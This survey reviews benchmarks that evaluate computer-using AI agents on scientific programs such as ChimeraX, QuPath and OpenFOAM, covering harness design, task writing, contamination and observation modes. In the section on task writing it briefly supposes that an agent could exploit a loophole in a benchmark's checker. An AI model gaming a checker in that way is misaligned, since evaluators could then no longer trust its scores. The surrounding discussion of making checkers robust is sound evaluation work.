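# Evaluating computer-using AI agents on scientific software

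## Computer-using agents and scientific software

A computer-using agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads a computer's state and issues mouse, keyboard or command actions to reach a stated goal. The model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Some agents work mainly through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons that a person operates with a mouse and keyboard. Others rely on the command-line interface (CLI), where typed commands or scripts control the software, and many agents use both.

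Scientists do much of their work in specialised programs. A structural biologist inspects proteins in a molecular viewer such as ChimeraX, a pathologist outlines tissue in an image tool such as QuPath, a geographer processes terrain in a mapping system such as GRASS GIS, and a materials scientist runs an electron microscope through an on-screen panel. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ScienceBoard* that learning such a program can take a person weeks, and they hope that agents will eventually do the same work in minutes. Agents could also be useful for instruments, some of which have no programming interface. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate these instruments through the control panel, as a person would.

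Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well agents operate scientific software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common procedure for running and scoring them. Operating scientific software is a different skill from answering questions about science. A model can correctly explain what a Julian date is and still fail to find the dialog box for setting it in an astronomy program.

### One pass through the loop

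That example comes from a ScienceBoard task, which is to set the Julian date to 2400000 in Celestia, a three-dimensional space simulator. The Julian date is a running count of days that astronomers use, and day 2,400,000 fell in November 1858.

Before the agent starts, a set-up script puts the computer into its initial state. The harness, which is the program around the model, then sends the model a text and an observation. In Sun and colleagues' set-up for Celestia, the text contains the instruction, a description of the software, the required reply format and the computer's password, and the observation is a screenshot of the whole desktop. The model replies with a short reflection and a few lines of Python code, which use the pyautogui library to control the mouse and keyboard. A single line can click a point on the screen or type a string. The harness runs the code, Celestia responds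 (for example, by opening a menu), and the harness sends the model a new screenshot with some record of earlier steps. The cycle then repeats.

The model can return a special word instead of code. DONE signals that the task is finished, and FAIL signals that it is impossible. WAIT makes the harness pause, which scientific programs often require. Another ScienceBoard task is to predict a protein's structure with AlphaFold from inside ChimeraX. The agent has to open the AlphaFold panel, enter the amino acid sequence, start the prediction and wait for it to finish.

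If neither stop signal comes, the run ends at the step budget, the maximum number of steps an agent may take. A step is one reply from the model, which may include several clicks and keystrokes. The experiments in *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, allowed 15 steps, while *OSWorld-Science* (2026) allows 100 for most tasks. The harness also determines what the model sees and how its replies are carried out. In OSWorld-Science, it shows the model the current screenshot and the last five pairs of screenshot and reply, executes at most ten actions from one reply, waits one second after running the code before capturing the next screen, and treats a reply it cannot parse as WAIT.

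An episode is one complete attempt, from the initial state to the stop signal or the limit. Its trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. Afterwards a checker, either a program or a judge, determines whether or how far the agent completed the task. For the Celestia task, the checker reads the simulator's internal clock and accepts any value less than one day from the target. Other tasks require the agent to produce an artifact, which is a file or object such as a plot, a molecular structure or a segmentation mask (a map of which parts of an image belong to, for example, a tumour).

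An agent can fail in its planning or in what researchers call grounding, which is turning an intended action into the correct place or control on the screen. A model that correctly plans to open the time menu but gives coordinates forty pixels too low has made a grounding error.

### The formal model

Papers in this field commonly describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. A decision process is a mathematical description of acting in stages. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, however the computer came to be in that state. The version that Sun and colleagues use has five parts:

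- *g*, the goal, which the agent receives as an instruction in ordinary language;
- *S*, the possible states of the computer, including its files, open programs and everything those programs hold in memory;
- *A*, the actions open to the agent;
- *O*, the observations it can receive;
- *T*, the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

At step *t* the computer is in state sₜ and the agent receives an observation oₜ. The agent then picks an action according to a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given the goal and a memory mₜ of recent observations and actions. The software moves to its next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). Multiplying over the steps gives the probability of a whole trajectory τ:

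p(τ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | g, mₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The formula in ScienceBoard also lets the policy depend on the full state sₜ, although in the paper's own description the agent never receives it.

The product has separate factors for the starting state, the agent and the software. A difference in score between two models therefore reflects the models alone only if the evaluators hold everything else fixed. The policy depends on the harness as well as the model, because the harness determines what mₜ contains.

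Xie and colleagues add a reward function that returns a number between 0 and 1. In *OSWorld-Science* the final score is R(τ, g) = E(s_T, F_T), where E is an evaluator specific to the goal g, s_T is the final state and F_T is the set of artifacts. The score depends only on how the trajectory τ ends, so an agent gets full marks for a correct result even if it took an odd route or, in principle, got there by luck.

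"Partially observable" means that the observation does not determine the state, so two computers can show the same screenshot and hold different data. For example, a CT scan is a block of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, and a viewer displays flat slices through it. Suppose an agent has to mark an anatomical landmark and clicks on it in one slice. The program stores three coordinates and takes the third from the displayed slice. If that is the wrong slice, the landmark is wrong, but the dot still appears in a sensible place and the agent cannot detect the error from that view.

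*OSWorld-Science* lists several kinds of state that may not appear on screen, including voxel coordinates, segmentation masks, model parameters and transformation matrices (the numbers that map one image onto another). An agent can often recover these values by opening a properties panel or printing them from a script, but this takes an extra step, and the agent has to know that the value exists and matters.

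### OSWorld as the template

Most of these conventions come from OSWorld. Its main set has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client, the LibreOffice office suite and the GIMP image editor. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, so the agent's mistakes do not affect the real machine. Evaluators can restore the virtual machine to a saved snapshot before every run.

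A configuration file defines each task. It specifies the snapshot, the files to download and the programs to open, so that the agent can start partway through a piece of work with a document already on the screen. It also specifies any clean-up after the agent stops, such as saving an open file, then the data to fetch and the function that scores them. One such function checks the browser's stored cookies to see whether the agent deleted Amazon's. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluation functions because no single test fits a spreadsheet, a mail client and a video player.

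The agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The tree is a structured text description of the elements on the screen, made for assistive technology such as screen readers. The agent can take any action possible with a mouse and keyboard, plus WAIT, FAIL and DONE. Some tasks are deliberately infeasible, and FAIL is the correct answer for those.

Xie and colleagues chose to score the outcome rather than compare the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, as several earlier benchmarks had done. They argue that such a comparison assumes one solution per task and penalises correct alternatives. The same objection applies to scientific programs, where a menu, a keyboard shortcut and a typed command may all produce the same plot.

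Later designers borrowed heavily from OSWorld. Sun and colleagues kept the Ubuntu virtual machine and the same kinds of observation, and added actions for submitting a written answer and for calling outside services. *OSWorld-Science* reuses OSWorld's basic agent and its prompting. Zou and colleagues departed from the design on one point, replacing the virtual machine with web pages that contain their simulated instruments.

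### How scientific software differs from office software

The most visible difference from tasks such as choosing a font from a list is in the controls. To take an image with the simulated scanning electron microscope in LabOSBench, an agent has to operate the chamber, choose a sample, prepare the vacuum, switch on the high voltage, adjust the image, scan and save. Many of these steps depend on earlier ones. Some settings, such as focus, are continuous, so the agent must move a slider, look at the picture and move the slider again. The panel doesn't show the right value, and the effect of a control depends on the instrument's current state.

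Finding the right control can also take expert knowledge. Sun and colleagues note that in GRASS GIS, the agent needs to know which module performs a given analysis before it can look for that module. Celestia poses a different difficulty because a crowded star field fills the screen with objects irrelevant to the task.

File formats and internal data cause trouble for evaluators as well as agents. Standard tools can read the cells of a spreadsheet, but scientific programs hold molecular models, map layers and simulation states in forms that outside tools may be unable to read. Sun and colleagues had to adapt the programs in their benchmark so that a checker could query their internal state, which for some programs meant changing and recompiling the source code.

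The most important difference for research is that a scientific result can look right and be wrong. *OSWorld-Science* documents a chemistry task in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had to reconstruct the structure of archangiumide, a large ring-shaped molecule, from an image. The agent spent most of its 68 steps enlarging crops of the image and mapping atoms and bonds to coordinates. It got the atoms, bonds and chemical formula right but misread the stereochemistry, the arrangement of groups in space around an atom, which chemists draw with solid and hashed wedges. It then converted its answer from SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into another format and back, and recomputed the formula and a standard identifier. These checks tested whether the answer was internally consistent. Each conversion preserved the inverted centre, so the error remained and the run scored zero.

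Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, failed in a similar way on a mapping task in the same benchmark. It had to align a radar image with an optical image of the same ground. It placed four control points, fitted a transformation to them and reported a mean error of about 2.8 pixels, but the error at 104 independent check points was 216 pixels. The model had measured the smaller error at the same four points it used for the fit, and a transformation fitted to so few points tends to match them closely even when it is inaccurate elsewhere in the image.

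Both are single runs, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Anyone who overlaid the two images would probably have noticed the 216-pixel shift, but an inverted centre in a SMILES string is very hard to spot without going back to the original drawing.

Scientific software isn't sharply distinct from office software. In a spreadsheet, formulas are hidden behind the numbers, and a wrong one can produce a plausible total. Scientific programs can also be easier for an agent in one respect, because many accept typed commands that bypass the crowded panels. Still, many of the possible errors in a scientific file aren't visible to the reader in the way a misplaced heading in a slide deck usually is.

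### From websites to scientific workflows

Benchmarks for computer-using agents began with web tasks. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, built working copies of shopping, forum, software-development and content-management sites and judged agents by whether they achieved the goal. In April 2024, *OSWorld* extended this approach from the browser to the whole desktop. Both papers tested models of the GPT-4 generation, so their value today lies in their methods.

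*ScienceBoard*, first posted in May 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026, introduced scientific programs to the evaluation of computer-using agents. It covers six fields, from biochemistry to theorem proving. In June 2026, LabOSBench added browser-based simulators of eight laboratory instruments. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a general benchmark, appeared the same month. Its workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, its environments change during the task, and its scoring gives detailed partial credit (a score between 0 and 1 for a task completed only in part). The Terminal-Bench team released Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026. Its tasks are research workflows contributed by scientists, and agents work from the command line, so it doesn't test the use of graphical interfaces. OSWorld-Science followed in September 2026 with tasks chosen for their scientific value, and it also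 studies the harness itself. In November 2026, *SciWorkBench* (2026) added tests of the judgements around an analysis, such as what to analyse and whether the data are reliable.

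## Building the test environment and the tasks

Benchmark designers have to choose programs, give a script a way to read them, and write tasks whose results the script can check. Most of these decisions are practical, but together they determine which parts of scientific work the score covers. ScienceBoard is the easiest example to follow because Sun and colleagues describe each stage.

### Choosing and modifying the programs

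The test environment is built on a virtual machine running Ubuntu 22.04 and includes one program for each of six fields: ChimeraX for biochemistry, GRASS GIS for geographic information, Celestia for astronomy, KAlgebra for algebra, Lean 4 for theorem proving and TeXstudio for scientific writing. KAlgebra is an educational calculator and plotting program. Lean 4 is a proof assistant, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. TeXstudio is an editor for LaTeX, the typesetting system common in mathematics and physics.

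A program had to represent its field, be free or open source, have a usable accessibility tree and run without a user account. Other researchers can rebuild an environment made of free software, and agents that read text instead of pixels need the accessibility tree. The designers also needed open source code because they had to change it.

Outside scripts often can't read what a scientific program holds in memory. Sun and colleagues therefore added a small server that starts together with the program's main window. It answers HTTP requests with the program's current internal state, such as the simulated time in Celestia or the list of displayed layers in GRASS GIS. Where a program had no suitable built-in remote control, they edited the source code and recompiled it. The server can also set part of the state, so a run can begin with the program configured for the task. The drawback is that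 the agent works in a patched copy of the program, and somebody may have to redo the patch when a new version comes out.

Closed-source programs can't be modified in this way, and OSWorld-Science includes several. Its checkers use the files and application state that the harness collects after the run. The designers built a separate disk image for each field to keep programs from conflicting. Most run Ubuntu, but the tasks for ANSYS Fluent, a commercial program for simulating fluid flow, run on Windows 10. For the commercial software, *OSWorld-Science* reports that the team obtained licences in advance and committed not to train agents on the recorded trajectories.

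### Writing the tasks

Five annotators wrote the tasks for ScienceBoard, all of them authors of the paper. They worked in five stages:

1. They collected tutorials and handbooks and practised each program's basic operations, such as plotting a lemniscate (a figure-of-eight curve) in KAlgebra.
2. Each annotator took a program, drafted instructions based on its functions and gave every draft a provisional difficulty.
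3. They used ChatGPT to make the wording uniform, then checked one another's drafts and dropped those that added no variety, were hard to execute or had more than one right answer.
4. They wrote start-up functions that download files and put the program into its initial state, for example by supplying a map or a protein sequence. A run begins only after all of these have succeeded.
5. They wrote the checkers, and two randomly chosen annotators carried out each task on separate virtual machines. Annotators also deliberately tried to deceive the checkers.

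The fifth stage is probably the most useful safeguard. A person who carries out the task will notice a missing file or an impossible instruction, and trying to cheat can expose a checker that accepts incorrect work. But the people who tried to cheat belonged to the small group that wrote the checkers, and an agent may find a loophole that none of them thought of.

The first two stages affect what the benchmark measures more than the others do. The annotators learned each program from its manual and wrote tasks around its functions. A typical task therefore starts from something the program can do, whereas a scientist usually starts from a question and looks for a program that can help answer it.

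The OSWorld-Science team tried to start from the question. They recruited researchers with PhD-level knowledge, gave them a template and asked them to propose tasks, then removed some proposals to keep the set varied. When experts had too little time or experience, or when usable material already existed, the team instead started from an existing task, such as one from a software tutorial, and worked with an AI assistant to propose and refine new questions in a similar setting.

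*OSWorld-Science* doesn't state how many tasks came from each method, but some clearly draw on teaching material. Four of the 14 ANSYS tasks derive from Fluent's own tutorials, and eight of the 20 statistics tasks are described to the agent as coursework questions for SAS, a commercial statistics package. Teaching material is useful because it has known answers and scientists do learn their software from it. However, it tends to be tidier than research data because difficulties that don't serve the lesson have been removed.

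Task writing includes installing the software, which went wrong in two places. The instructions for 22 chemistry tasks name GChemPaint as the tool for redrawing a molecule from a picture, but the evaluation image didn't contain that program. An agent could still write the required file by other means. The instructions for one biology task state that Mnova, a program for analysing nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, is already installed. The installation step had failed, and 11 of the 12 models installed it themselves. The released version of the task corrects this. Having a person try the tasks in the final image, as in ScienceBoard's fifth stage, would probably have caught both mistakes.

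### Does "workflow" describe ScienceBoard?

ScienceBoard's 169 tasks are spread fairly evenly over six programs. Each program accounts for between 15% and 20% of the tasks, except TeXstudio, which accounts for about 9%. The annotators rated 53.8% of the tasks easy, 28.4% medium and 16.6% hard, and the remaining two are open problems. A task takes 9.0 steps and 124 seconds on average.

The paper's title calls these tasks "realistic scientific workflows", but two minutes is a short time for a workflow, and many of the tasks are closer to single operations. In one, the agent has to display a single named layer in GRASS GIS and hide the rest. In another, it has to find a point in the Mediterranean Sea and delete it, and in a third, it has to download a protein structure into ChimeraX from a public database. A scientist might do any of these as a small part of a morning's work.

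The word better fits a minority of the tasks, such as the cross-application ones, in which the agent obtains a result in one program and writes it up in TeXstudio. Sun and colleagues describe the hard tasks as involving complex calculations, several programs or long-range planning. Duration is also a poor measure for the Lean tasks, because a proof can take few steps to type and still be hard to find. Short tasks are also useful for diagnosis, since a failure after nine steps is much easier to explain than one after ninety. Still, more than half the tasks are rated easy, so the overall score mostly reflects whether an agent can operate the programs, and much less whether it can carry an analysis through.

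In each of OSWorld-Science's 14 tasks for OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid dynamics program, the agent has to set up a simulation on a coarse and a fine mesh, run both until the solution settles, and export the two results. In the Mnova task, it has to start from a spectrometer's raw signal and assign every hydrogen atom in the molecule. Runs with full credit took a median of 19 steps overall and 44.5 in the ANSYS tasks. These step counts aren't strictly comparable with those of the other benchmark, because one step can contain several actions.

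Even here, the task writer has already made many of the decisions. The ANSYS instructions fix the solver settings and name the two to six quantities to report. Ten of the ANSYS tasks form pairs. In one task the agent sets up and solves a case, and in the other it reads values from a finished solution that the designers supply. These decisions make grading reliable, but they mean the agent doesn't have to choose the model and settings, which takes up much of a simulation specialist's time.

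### The make-up of OSWorld-Science

The 146 tasks cover seven fields very unevenly:

| Field | Tasks | Share | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 43 | 29.5% | ChemDraw (drawing molecules), ASKCOS (planning syntheses), a PDF viewer |
| Physics | 31 | 21.2% | OpenFOAM and ANSYS (fluid flow and heat), CIAO with DS9 (X-ray astronomy) |
| Medicine | 26 | 17.8% | QuPath (pathology), Weasis and 3D Slicer (radiology) |
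| Statistics | 20 | 13.7% | SAS and R |
| Biology | 18 | 12.3% | EEGLAB (brain recordings), PyMOL (protein structures) and Mnova (NMR) |
| Geographic information | 6 | 4.1% | QGIS (mapping) |
| Linguistics | 2 | 1.4% | Praat (speech analysis) |

The paper lists 17 programs but 14 "software configurations". A configuration is the software label attached to a task, and the counts differ because three labels (SAS/R, PyMOL/MNOVA and CIAO+DS9) name two programs each. Four configurations (QuPath, ChemDraw, ASKCOS and SAS/R) account for 85 tasks, or 58.2% of the set, so the tasks are less varied than the list of programs suggests.

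A label also doesn't guarantee that an agent used the program. Nine statistics tasks offer SAS through a cloud service, with the sign-in page already open and the password saved. Most of their instructions recommend SAS but add that the choice of software doesn't affect the grade. In 108 runs on these tasks, only one agent produced its answer with SAS, and the others nearly always worked in R or Python from a terminal. That choice is sensible, and many statisticians would make it too, but it means that these tasks measure statistical programming and provide almost no evidence of how well agents operate SAS. The Praat tasks forbid scripts and terminal commands, so the agent has to use the program's interface. *OSWorld-Science* also concludes from the SAS runs that a task meant to test a program has to make that program necessary.

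The uneven spread also affects the average. If every task counts equally, chemistry has more than 21 times the weight of linguistics. The designers recommend also reporting an average over fields, which weights the seven fields equally. But then each linguistics task contributes 7.1% of the total and each chemistry task 0.33%, so a single lucky run in Praat could move the score noticeably. Neither weighting reflects how scientists divide their time. That would require sampling tasks from records of actual research, which neither benchmark did. *OSWorld-Science* attributes the distribution to the state of the collection effort so far.

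A larger set would help, but tasks of this kind are expensive to write. Terminal-Bench Science, the command-line benchmark, has only 70.

### What the choices leave out

ScienceBoard's ban on logins and paid software affected its choice of programs. KAlgebra was written for education, and Celestia is a planetarium program that shows the sky but doesn't process observations. The astronomy tasks in OSWorld-Science use CIAO and DS9, which astronomers use to analyse data from the Chandra X-ray telescope. One task requires the agent to count the photons from a quasar and subtract the background. CIAO and DS9 are free, so licence costs can't fully explain the choice of Celestia. The accessibility requirement may also exclude some professional programs, since a program that draws its own controls can be easy for a person to use but provide no usable text description of those controls.

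Researchers need their own licences to repeat the SAS or ANSYS tasks. Because some of the programs are licensed, the OSWorld-Science team also doesn't plan to publish all of the trajectories.

Live services cause problems in a benchmark but are hard to avoid. One biology task in OSWorld-Science uses SynergyFinder, a public web server for analysing drug combinations. One day the server dropped every session, and the team had to leave three runs unscored. Each visit also begins with a security dialog that contains a test for bots. A locally hosted copy would solve the problem of dropped sessions. ScienceBoard also depends on the network despite its ban on logins, because ChimeraX fetches structures and predictions from outside servers. When Sun and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times, the algebra results were stable but the biochemistry results showed slight variation, which they suspect came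 from connection problems or a slow system. Much of current biology depends on online databases, so a benchmark without them would be more stable but less representative of the work.

Neither benchmark includes physical equipment. Sun and colleagues describe laboratory work as a future step, and LabOSBench covers only simulated control panels. An agent therefore never has to deal with a contaminated sample or a detector that has drifted out of calibration.

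The most important exclusion for research is probably that of tasks with more than one acceptable answer, which ScienceBoard's annotators removed in the third stage. OSWorld-Science accepts tasks with a single definite solution and tasks with a numerical result that must fall within some distance of a reference value. Neither kind covers exploratory analysis, such as looking through a new dataset for anything that deserves attention, or cases where two competent specialists would disagree. Such cases can still be included by accident, since the reference answer for the Mnova task is a "best-effort assignment" that the designers intend experts to review.

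Most of these exclusions probably make the benchmarks easier than research. The remaining tasks have clear instructions, clean inputs and known answers, and manuals or tutorials cover many of the operations. Other features make the benchmarks harder. In the Mnova task, seven of the 12 models never opened the spectrum, mainly because they couldn't get through the program's licence and registration dialogs. A working chemist completes those dialogs once, or a technician has already done it, so a score of zero on that task is weak evidence about an agent's ability to analyse a spectrum. I expect the benchmarks are easier than research overall, but nobody has measured this.

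### Keeping the tasks working

A task written for one version of a program can fail on the next, so designers usually freeze the version. The OSWorld-Science statistics image, for example, contains R 4.4.3, and its fluid-dynamics tasks use OpenFOAM v2512. In one OpenFOAM task, GPT-5.6 Sol gave two settings files the names that a rival distribution of the program uses, and the solver didn't accept them until the agent corrected the names. The same first attempt might have worked with a different version in the image.

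A frozen image keeps scores comparable over time, but it falls behind the software that scientists use. Software outside the image can also change. Two of the QuPath tasks require the agent to download an extension from the project's release page during the run. If the project moves that page, or if the newest extension no longer supports the frozen version of QuPath, the tasks will break even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

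Benchmarks on scientific software are too new to have much of a maintenance record, but OSWorld gives an idea of how much work maintenance can take. Fifteen months after its release, XLANG, the research group that maintains it, announced a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. About ten people had spent roughly two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. That is up to 20 person-months of work for 369 tasks in ordinary office and desktop programs. Scientific tasks could well need more, because judging a complaint about a pathology task requires someone who knows pathology.

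As a benchmark ages, the tasks people run also change. Eight OSWorld tasks require manual configuration, and the official site lets evaluators leave them out and report a score on the other 361. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives 361 as the size of the benchmark. By default, the version of OSWorld in Inspect, the British government's evaluation software, skips tasks that need a network connection. It also leaves out the Thunderbird tasks because their stored login details no longer work and cause error windows to open. Two scores reported for OSWorld may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

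### Leaks into training data

A published task can end up in the training data for later models, and a model that has seen the answer may pass without the skill the task was meant to test. This is called contamination. The version of *ScienceBoard* posted in May 2025 already had 169 tasks from the same process, so newer models may have seen them in training. As a small precaution, Sun and colleagues made the screen resolution adjustable, partly so that a model can't rely on memorised pixel positions.

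Epoch AI rates OSWorld's contamination risk as medium. The public dataset *Lite.OSWorld v1* contains altered versions of OSWorld tasks, such as a request to switch on a privacy setting in Chrome, together with responses that its records attribute to a GPT-5.5 "teacher". Developers commonly train smaller models on recordings of this kind. The dataset shows that people are turning public test tasks into material well suited to training, though it isn't evidence that any particular model trained on it.

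The OSWorld-Science data includes a contamination watermark. The paper doesn't explain how it works, but such a mark is usually a unique string placed in the files. Developers can search for the string and remove those files before training, and researchers can later test whether a model can reproduce it. This protects against accidental training on the data if developers do the filtering. It would do little against a dataset like *Lite.OSWorld v1*, because someone who rewrites a task and records a new solution is likely to omit the string.

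Restricting access is a stronger way to keep reference answers out of training data. *GeoScience-QGIS-CUA*, an archive of 36 runs on three mapping tasks from the OSWorld-Science project, includes the reference answers, so its owners review every access request by hand. As a result, outsiders can't easily check the grading.

None of these measures helps when the answer was public before anyone wrote the task. The Mnova task uses 6-bromoindole, a known compound. At its second step, before Mnova was installed, Claude Opus 5 wrote out a complete assignment from memory that would have scored 0.70. It then installed the program, opened the spectrum, analysed it and scored 0.75. Chemists also draw on what they remember, so this wasn't cheating, but most of the credit was available without using the software. Designers could avoid the problem by using an unpublished spectrum of a new compound, but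 they would then need an expert to work out the reference answer from scratch.

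## Screenshots, accessibility trees and command lines

The same model can score very differently on the same tasks depending on whether the harness sends it a screenshot or a text description of the screen, and whether the model may type commands.

### Four kinds of observation

*ScienceBoard* compares four settings:

- **Screenshot.** The agent receives an image of the whole desktop, by default at 1920 × 1080 pixels.
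- **Accessibility tree.** The agent receives only text. A full tree can exceed what a model can read at once, so Sun and colleagues filter out non-essential elements and keep the type, name, text, position and size of the rest.
- **Both.** The agent receives the screenshot and the filtered tree.
- **Set-of-Mark.** The harness draws a numbered box on the screenshot around each element in the filtered tree and adds some text about the elements. The agent can then write "click tag 2" in its code without working out any coordinates.

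The accessibility tree gives exact positions for buttons and menus. But programs usually draw a map or a night sky as a single picture, so the tree is likely to list the toolbar around the picture and nothing inside it. Set-of-Mark takes its boxes from the tree, so it is likely to leave the contents of the picture unmarked too.

The agent has the same actions in all four settings. It can use the mouse and keyboard, signal WAIT, DONE or FAIL, submit a written answer with ANS, and call an outside service. It can also replace dozens of clicks with a short script, run either in the Ubuntu terminal or in the scientific program itself.

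### Changing only the observation

These are the success rates of five models in *ScienceBoard*, where the overall score is the plain average of the six fields:

| Model | Screenshot | Tree | Both | Set-of-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.20% | – | 24.20% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.33% | – | 16.98% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.48% | 12.12% | 15.79% | 11.93% |
| GPT-4o | 1.58% | 7.10% | 14.45% | 4.24% |
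| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.15% | 4.49% | 12.32% | 2.09% |

All five models did best when given both screenshots and text. GPT-4o solved almost no tasks from screenshots alone but did much better with the text, which suggests that it could often choose the right action but couldn't locate where to click.

The percentages for GPT-5 correspond to 15 solved tasks with screenshots alone and 42 with the tree added. Of the 27 extra tasks, 22 are in algebra and biochemistry, one is in astronomy and two are in mapping. This pattern fits the gap described above, since the tree is most useful when the target is a button or a text field. However, algebra and biochemistry tasks also often accept typed commands, so the tree may not fully explain the pattern.

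An inconsistency in the paper makes the size of GPT-5's gain less certain. In an appendix, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode at medium effort solved 41.9% of the algebra tasks from screenshots and 48.4% with the tree added, and the scores for mapping were identical. On those figures, the tree adds only a few points. But another table in that appendix lists 41.9% for algebra and 62.1% for biochemistry as screenshot results, at the same reply limit as the main experiments. Those are nearly the same as GPT-5's scores in the main table for the screenshot and tree together. The appendix may have mislabeled results for the two together as screenshot results, in which case it is no evidence against the larger gain.

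These models are now old, and newer ones can do more without the accessibility tree. GPT-5.5 scored 18.31% from screenshots alone, about twice GPT-5's score. The *OSWorld-Science* harness sends only screenshots, and the best model tested still averaged 73.7%, though on a different set of tasks.

### Why numbered marks can hurt

The three models in the table tested with Set-of-Mark did worse with it than with the plain screenshot and tree, even though choosing a number should be easier than estimating where to click. Sun and colleagues suspect that scientific programs put too many elements on the screen. In a dense star field, the boxes and numbers add clutter to an image that is already hard to read. On a map, they may also cover small labels and symbols that the agent needs. A target such as a particular star or a bend in a river may have no number at all.

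The astronomy scores partly support this explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, each solved six of the 33 Celestia tasks with the screenshot and tree, but only one with marks. But GPT-4o solved one astronomy task in each setting. Its losses with marks were in biochemistry, where it fell from 11 solved tasks to one, and in algebra, from seven to two. Crowded star charts can't explain those drops, and nobody seems to have tested what caused them.

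### Grounding on professional screens

An agent that gets only a screenshot has to locate the controls it needs in the image, a task called grounding. This is difficult in professional programs because they pack many small controls into a large window.

The usual test is ScreenSpot-Pro. It has 1,581 samples from 23 applications in five industries, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Each sample pairs a high-resolution screenshot with an instruction, and the model has to locate the element that the instruction refers to. Scientific software is one of six categories, each with separate scores for text targets and icons.

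Progress has been fast. In a comparison in *AutoFocus* (2026), GPT-4o located 0.8% of the targets. The highest score in a table of published results in *MHVF* (2026) is 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with coarse-to-fine cropping. Cropping methods like this enlarge a chosen region of the screen so that a tiny icon fills more of the image. Much smaller open models, such as the four-billion-parameter model in *BiGrounder* (2026) at 66.6%, locate about two-thirds of the targets.

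Icons remain much harder to locate than text. The model trained in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) located 72.0% of text targets but 32.9% of icons. In scientific programs, it located 79.9% of text targets. A researcher can learn what an unlabelled toolbar icon does by hovering over it or asking a colleague, but a model given a single still image can do neither.

A method that scores well on ScreenSpot-Pro can score much lower on another test. The zooming method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) scores 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 77.8% on OSWorld-G, a set of single-step tasks derived from OSWorld, but 44.7% on UI-Vision, another test of desktop software.

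These scores depend heavily on the set-up. *AutoGUIWorld* reports a score of 31.7% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before any extra training, while *BiGrounder* reports 64.5% for it on the same benchmark. The two evaluations must have used different set-ups, so scores from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking models.

Grounding tests also cover only part of what scientific programs require. Their targets are mostly controls, and a model can pass by finding the centre of a button. Outlining a tumour in QuPath, by contrast, requires tracing a long, accurate path through an image with no labels.

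### Typing commands instead of clicking

Agents can avoid the grounding problem in many scientific programs by typing commands. In ChimeraX, for example, a user can fetch a protein structure by typing "open" followed by the structure's database code. *ScienceBoard* classifies 58.0% of its tasks as a mixture of graphical and command-line work, 22.5% as graphical only and 19.5% as command-line only.

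ChimeraX offers nearly all of its functions through both its graphical interface and its command line, so Sun and colleagues used it to test how much agents depend on commands. They disabled the command line and told the agents not to try to reopen it. When given a screenshot and the accessibility tree, GPT-4o and the open model InternVL3 clearly did worse without the command line, while Qwen2.5-VL was largely unaffected. The paper shows these results only as bar charts. With the other three kinds of observation, agents that had both routes did about as well as those with only the graphical interface, or better. All three models are several generations old, and the test covers one program with 29 tasks.

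Using commands introduces its own errors. Some agents in *ScienceBoard* wrote commands with the wrong name or parameters when they could have clicked a visible button instead. Others guessed a function's name and searched for it repeatedly when they could have browsed the menus.

In *OSWorld-Science*, 122 of the 146 tasks (83.6%) allow commands and the other 24 allow only graphical actions. The share of graphical actions depends mainly on the software, and is 29% of the agents' steps in OpenFOAM and 90% in Praat. People would probably also use few graphical actions in OpenFOAM, since they normally edit text files and start the solver from a terminal.

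In 83% of the 86 tasks that allowed the comparison, runs that earned full credit used the command line for a larger share of their steps than other runs did, with a median difference of 11 percentage points. The difference disappears among runs of the same model in the same field. Stronger models both use more commands and succeed more often, so the overall difference is not evidence that evaluators should push agents towards the terminal.

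### The same tasks by mouse and by command

Comparing results from separate benchmarks can't show which interface works better, because the tasks and checkers also differ. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested graphical and command-line agents on the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same task instructions, starting states and checkers. The graphical agents could only use the mouse and keyboard on visible controls, and were told not to open a terminal or scripting console. The command-line agents had to use "skills", ready-made commands for each application from the CLI-Anything project. They could inspect files from the shell but not edit them directly.

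The best graphical agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 48.2% for the best command-line agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.4, the command-line completion rate was only 24.3%. The best command-line agent was faster, taking 188 seconds per task compared with 456 for the best graphical agent.

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed command-line runs and attributed 93.8% of them to skills that lacked an operation or didn't work as documented. In one task, the agent had to add chapter labels to an Audacity recording, but the skill couldn't reliably create them. By their count, the original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the checkers tested. They then had GPT-5.5 repair the skills until they could satisfy every condition, and the success rate rose to 69.3%.

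This experiment shows that a low command-line score can come largely from a poor set of commands. Its last number isn't fair evidence that commands work better, though, because the repairs used the checkers' own requirements. The new skills therefore fitted the test and might not help on new tasks.

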